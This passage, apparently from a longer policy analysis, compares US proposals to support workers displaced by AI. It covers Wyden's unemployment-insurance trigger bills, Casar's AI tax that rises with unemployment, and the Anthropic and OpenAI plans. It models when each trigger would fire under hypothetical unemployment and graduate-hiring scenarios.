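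The bill would fix most of the faults that made Extended Benefits start late and stop early. It would drop the look-back, count people on extended benefits in the insured rate, and let claimants finish their extra weeks after the program switches off in their state. The federal government would pay the full cost, so states would no longer have a financial reason to avoid the more sensitive trigger. The bill-tracking page *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* on wtfvote.us lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on July 16, 2025.

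Wyden's newer bill deals more directly with AI. In October 2026, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced the draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer co-sponsors. The draft again includes a section on the triggers, and Blake reports the same maximum of 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment. A new program, Transition Wages, would pay people displaced by technological change for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain. Someone who used 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 extended weeks and 26 weeks of Transition Wages would receive 104 weeks of support, which probably explains press reports of up to two years.

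Wyden would raise money for worker assistance through a separate tax on data center operators. Both proposals were still drafts in late October, and Blake thought they were unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled committee.

### An AI tax that rises with unemployment

Representative Greg Casar of Texas would use a trigger to raise money instead of extending benefits. His *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) went to two House committees on August 6, 2026. It would tax large AI companies and spend the revenue on jobs in areas such as child care, elder care and housing construction.

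Under the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would pay the larger of two amounts. The first is initially 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process (tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes). The second is initially 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies. A company that processed $10 billion worth of tokens and had $8 billion in revenue from AI services would owe $240 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than the $200 million due on its tokens.

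The rates increase when unemployment goes above 5%. The bill uses a measure called U-4, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. U-4 adds discouraged workers to the official count. These are people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the official rate.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) argues that the tax would also save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get when they automate. At the starting rates, it would save very few. An employer who saves about $44,600 a year by replacing a clerk with $20,000 software would pay only $600 more if the software company passed on a 3% tax in full.

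The revenue may also be small compared with the need. If AI services brought in $150 billion a year, an invented figure, a 3% tax would raise $4.5 billion. At $75,000 a job, including health coverage and administration, that would pay for 60,000 jobs. In the 5-year case for AI, employers would eliminate 2.4 million jobs a year. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, but it would have to be about 20 times as high to fund jobs for just half of the people who lost theirs.

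The tax depends on sales of AI, so it could raise substantial revenue even if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. AI could sell very well as a tool that makes employees more productive, and companies would then pay the starting rates with no job losses to offset. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues, however, that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs.

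Casar's tax starts low and rises after people are already out of work, whereas Lehr and Restrepo's automation tax starts high and then falls. Casar's timing makes sense for raising money when more people need jobs, but less sense for slowing the job losses.

### Plans that are not yet bills

*Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (Axios, February 2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was working on a bill that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. Grant programs, loan programs and regulators would then have to prioritize employment, but the trigger would not by itself pay anyone. A companion bill would tax AI companies and fund retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits. Schatz does not appear to have introduced either bill since.

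Anthropic divides its proposals into three tiers by unemployment rate. The first tier, at about 5%, covers a labor market that looks normal, so Anthropic wants most of its measures now. These measures include wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, and investment accounts that would give all Americans a financial stake in AI's growth. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon, because savings take years to build up.

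If unemployment reached about 10%, the government would expand unemployment insurance and retraining. It would also make monthly payments to people who had used up their benefits and to new entrants who could not find work after a documented search. The last tier would begin when unemployment exceeded its historical peak. Benefits would then move toward the same basic amount for everyone, because Anthropic thinks paying people in proportion to their old wages becomes harder to justify when they have been out of work for years. Anthropic mentions a universal basic income and taxes on AI use as possibilities but does not yet endorse them.

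US unemployment has reached the 10% threshold only three times since World War II, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. Anthropic wants the responses ready in advance, but it puts reform of the Extended Benefits trigger in the 10% tier. The current trigger is supposed to take effect at 6.5%, so Congress would have to reform it long before unemployment reached 10% for the reform to be much use.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but it doesn't define them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas exploratory. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

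### If unemployment rises steadily

Suppose unemployment has been 4.5% for a year and then rises by 0.1 percentage points a month in every state. The 4.5% is not the latest official figure. U-4 starts at 4.8%, and the labor force stays at 170 million. The table shows which month's figures would trigger each rule. Those figures would be published a month later.

| Rule | Month | Unemployment rate | Additional people out of work |
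|---|---|---|---|
| Casar: tax rate starts to rise | 3 | 4.8% | 0.5 million |
| Wyden: 13 extra weeks, through the half-point rise | 6 | 5.1% | 1.0 million |
| Wyden: 13 extra weeks, through the 5.5% level | 11 | 5.6% | 1.9 million |
| Schatz: government-wide response | 15 | 6.0% | 2.6 million |
| Current Extended Benefits, in states that use the total rate | 21 | 6.6% | 3.6 million |
| Wyden: 52 extra weeks | 41 | 8.6% | 7.0 million |
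| Anthropic: 10% tier | 55 | 10.0% | 9.4 million |
| Anthropic: above the postwar record of 14.8% | 104 | 14.9% | 17.7 million |

The 5.5% rule triggers in month 11 because it uses a three-month average. Schatz's rule requires two full quarters above 5.5%, and the first such quarter covers months 10 to 12. The table has no row for OpenAI because OpenAI's list gives no numbers.

Casar's result assumes that the tax uses monthly figures. A 12-month average of U-4 would not pass 5% until month 7. Either way, the trigger raises a tax rate, and the money still has to go through a grant competition before anyone gets a job.

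Under Wyden's half-point rule, extra weeks of benefits would start just as most people's regular benefits ran out. A worker who lost her job at the start of month 1 would use up 26 weeks of regular benefits at about the end of month 6. Florida pays for only 12 weeks, so the same worker there would use up her benefits in month 3 and wait several months for the extra weeks. Wyden's bills would close this gap by requiring every state to offer at least 26 weeks.

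If unemployment started at 4.2%, each rule with a fixed level would fire about three months later, but the half-point rule would still fire in month 6. In a slow transition where unemployment rose by only 0.03 points a month, the half-point rule would never fire, because unemployment would never rise by half a point within a year. The 5.5% rule would fire in month 35. Wyden's bill requires both conditions to be met, so it would not fire in a transition that slow.

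Anthropic's 10% tier would begin more than four and a half years after unemployment started rising. A faster shock would shorten the wait, but the rules would take effect in much the same order.

### If employers stop hiring graduates

In this scenario, employers hire 400,000 fewer graduates over a year, and nobody loses a job. Of the graduates who miss out, 150,000 keep looking for work, 150,000 take full-time jobs in cafés and shops, and 100,000 go back to school and stop looking.

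Only the 150,000 who are still looking for work count as unemployed, which raises the unemployment rate from 4.5% to about 4.6%. Even if all the students counted as discouraged workers, U-4 would be no higher than about 4.95%. The insured unemployment rate wouldn't change, because none of these people have a UI claim. No trigger with a stated threshold would fire, though one of OpenAI's triggers might if the company defined disruption to include lost hiring.

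Two of the proposals would still help because parts of them need no trigger. Wyden's Jobseeker Allowance would be permanent and open to new entrants. If all 150,000 jobseekers drew $250 a week for the full 26 weeks, it would cost $975 million. They would qualify for it more easily than for ordinary UI, since applicants mainly need to be looking for work, be at least 19 or have finished high school, and have an income below a fairly high limit. Casar's tax would apply at its starting rates, so some graduates might get jobs it paid for.

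Anthropic's monthly payments would suit these graduates too, since they cover entrants who can't find work. But the payments belong to the 10% tier, so someone who graduated into this job market would probably never receive one. The government could fix this by making payments to new entrants permanent, as Wyden proposes, or by tying them to a different indicator.

### Indicators other than unemployment

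The employment rate of people aged 22 to 25 would be a better trigger for these graduates. There are roughly 17 million Americans of that age, so the 250,000 who are still looking for work or have gone back to school would lower the group's employment rate by about 1.5 percentage points, enough to activate a trigger set at a one-point fall. The national unemployment rate would rise by only 0.1 points.

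This trigger would also fire in ordinary recessions, and perhaps when more young people chose to stay in school. This hardly matters for payments to unemployed graduates, because a graduate who can't find work in an ordinary recession needs the money just as much. It would matter more for a tax on AI companies, which would owe more because of a recession they might not have caused. Casar's bill already has this problem, although it lets the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies.

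The employment rate would still count the 150,000 graduates in cafés and shops as employed. Anthropic suggests watching underemployment, wages, labor force participation and workers' share of national income alongside unemployment, but gives no thresholds for them. Wage data might show that graduates were taking worse jobs. Participation falls when people retire, so a trigger based on it would need to exclude older workers. Workers' share of income can fall because profits are booming, even if nobody has become poorer, so it is a poor signal for emergency payments.

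Measures of AI use would give an earlier signal, but heavy use doesn't always lead to job losses, so a trigger based on use alone could raise false alarms. A rule could require both heavy AI use and falling employment in the same occupations. This would reduce false alarms and make a link between AI and the job losses more plausible, but it would delay help whenever one of the two figures came out late.

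### Who should produce the data

Several bills would improve the data without tying any help to it. The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor, improve occupational forecasts that involve automation, and add questions about AI to federal surveys, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), one of its sponsors. Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours.

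Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to report how people use their products and how this affects workers. Its own index, based on use of its model Claude, shows what different occupations use AI for. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's data is incomplete. Using such data to determine taxes or payments would also create a conflict of interest, since under a tax like Casar's, an AI company could be reporting numbers that raised its own tax bill. Employers and states have similar incentives. Company data could still help researchers decide which occupations to watch.

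A federal statistical agency is a better source for the trigger, because it has no tax to avoid and publishes on a fixed schedule. Politics can still disrupt its work. President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and a government shutdown that autumn left October without an official unemployment rate. The Census Bureau also reworded its survey question on AI, and such a change can prevent the comparison with earlier years that a trigger relies on. A law could reduce some of these risks by setting the trigger's formula and naming a backup data series.

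Anthropic also proposes a small government unit to track AI through the economy and flag early signals that should lead to a policy response. Such a unit might notice a collapse in graduate hiring before anyone had written a trigger for it. But if help starts only when officials act on the unit's warnings, workers will again have to wait for a decision.

### Help for AI's victims, for everyone, or for very few

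Even with an effective trigger, policymakers must decide who should get the help. One option is a program reserved for people who lost their jobs to AI, such as Dunn's "AI Adjustment Assistance" or Wyden's Transition Wages. A personal finance writer whom Blake interviewed supports Wyden's plan because finding another job and rebuilding a career are "two very different problems". A claims handler whose occupation is disappearing may need a year or two of income and training, which would be unnecessary for a waiter between restaurants. It would also be fair for AI companies to pay for such a program, since they profit from the change.

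Limiting the program also saves a lot of money. At the average UI benefit of $492 a week, 26 weeks of extra support costs about $12,800 a person. If AI displaces 132,000 workers a year, as Goldman estimates, the program would cost $1.7 billion a year if everyone took the full amount. Covering all displaced workers, about 2.5 million a year, would cost almost 19 times as much.

The main weakness is the cause test, which is hard to apply to AI and excludes graduates who were never hired. An alternative would be to publish a list of occupations in which employment has fallen sharply and make anyone laid off from them eligible. If payroll clerks were on the list, a clerk would qualify even if her employer had gone bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI. Nobody would have to investigate each case, but the list would help some people whom AI had not harmed, miss others in unlisted occupations, and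 still exclude graduates.

Supporters of general insurance would cover workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* wants a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". NELP points out that most jobless workers aren't currently eligible for benefits. Its *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* says Congress scrambled to create emergency programs in recent downturns because regular unemployment insurance was weak. Monroe (2026), in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, also recommends preparing for AI by investing in programs that make the economy more resilient.

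This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on correctly predicting how AI will affect jobs. If AI eliminates few jobs, better insurance will still help in the next ordinary recession. The approach also uses an existing system, which is the main feature the faster programs in other countries shared.

It also costs more, and much of that cost arises whether or not a trigger is met. Wyden's October bill would require states to replace 75% of a worker's earnings in her best recent quarter, up to a cap no lower than two-thirds of the state's average wage. In a state where the average is $1,200 a week, someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get $750, about 50% more than today's average benefit. Higher payments can help people hold out for a better-matched job, but they can also keep them out of work for longer. If states funded the higher benefits through payroll taxes, as they usually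 do, employing people would become more expensive compared with buying software.

General insurance also does little to help workers change careers. A 55-year-old secretary whose occupation is shrinking could draw benefits for a year and a half and be no closer to a new occupation. Wyden's October bill addresses this by combining general insurance with Transition Wages. This is sensible because a mistake about the cause of her layoff would then deprive her of the retraining support but not of her basic income.

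Other people see little need for new help. Experts told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that AI's biggest effect may be changing the tasks people do at work rather than causing mass unemployment. The employment data so far are consistent with that. Companies and workers have adapted to new technology before, and a program designed for the wrong problem could spend years training people for jobs that don't last. GovAI warns that overreacting to fears about AI could waste resources, and that preparing too little could leave workers without support.

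Skeptics can make a good case against taxes specific to AI. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect such a tax to do far less than its supporters hope. Patel and Gordon would instead change how the government taxes capital in general, because AI's gains are likely to keep going disproportionately to capital.

The possibility that AI will not cause mass unemployment is a weaker argument against a trigger than against permanent spending, because a trigger for extra weeks of unemployment insurance will cost almost nothing if unemployment stays low. Skeptics who oppose a trigger would have to argue that Congress could respond quickly enough once the harm became clear, and apart from 2020, its record is poor.

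Waiting might also be reasonable if the Federal Reserve could restore jobs by cutting interest rates, as it tries to do in an ordinary recession. But Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said the Fed's normal tools might not reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation (quoted in Kumaresan, 2026, *AI Tax Coming?*). Cheaper borrowing can persuade a company to expand, but it may do so by buying more AI.

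### Payment systems that must exist first

Wyden's plan for extra weeks of UI would be the easiest to deliver, because states already know who the claimants are and how much to pay them. The Jobseeker Allowance would be harder. A new graduate, for example, may have no wage record, so an agency would have to use other sources to confirm her identity, her income and that she has no UI claim. When unemployment is above 7.5%, the 2025 bill would also raise payments to roughly 75% of earnings in the latest tax year for people with a documented history of self-employment. A freelance illustrator who had earned $52,000 would get about $750 a week, but only if the agency could check her tax records.

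States struggled with similar checks in 2020. Anthropic recommends modernizing the states' systems. A permanent allowance would also help, because agencies would use the system every week and could fix problems while claims were low. If the program stayed dormant until a trigger fired, agencies would discover many of those problems only when they had the most applicants.

Casar's plan would need the most preparation. The tax on AI services would begin a year after the bill became law. A new Work Protection Administration would then have to choose among applications from states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits, and the winners would have to hire people. The community program under NAFTA took more than three years to write its guidelines and start paying out. A rising tax rate would add money to the fund but would not speed up any of these steps.

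Wyden's October bill gives states until January 1, 2028, to meet most of its minimum standards for regular UI. Suppose that in January 2027 Congress passed the bill and unemployment began rising by 0.1 percentage points a month. The half-point rise would come in June 2027. A Florida worker laid off in February could have used up her 12 weeks of benefits by then, and the state would still have six months before it had to offer 26 weeks.
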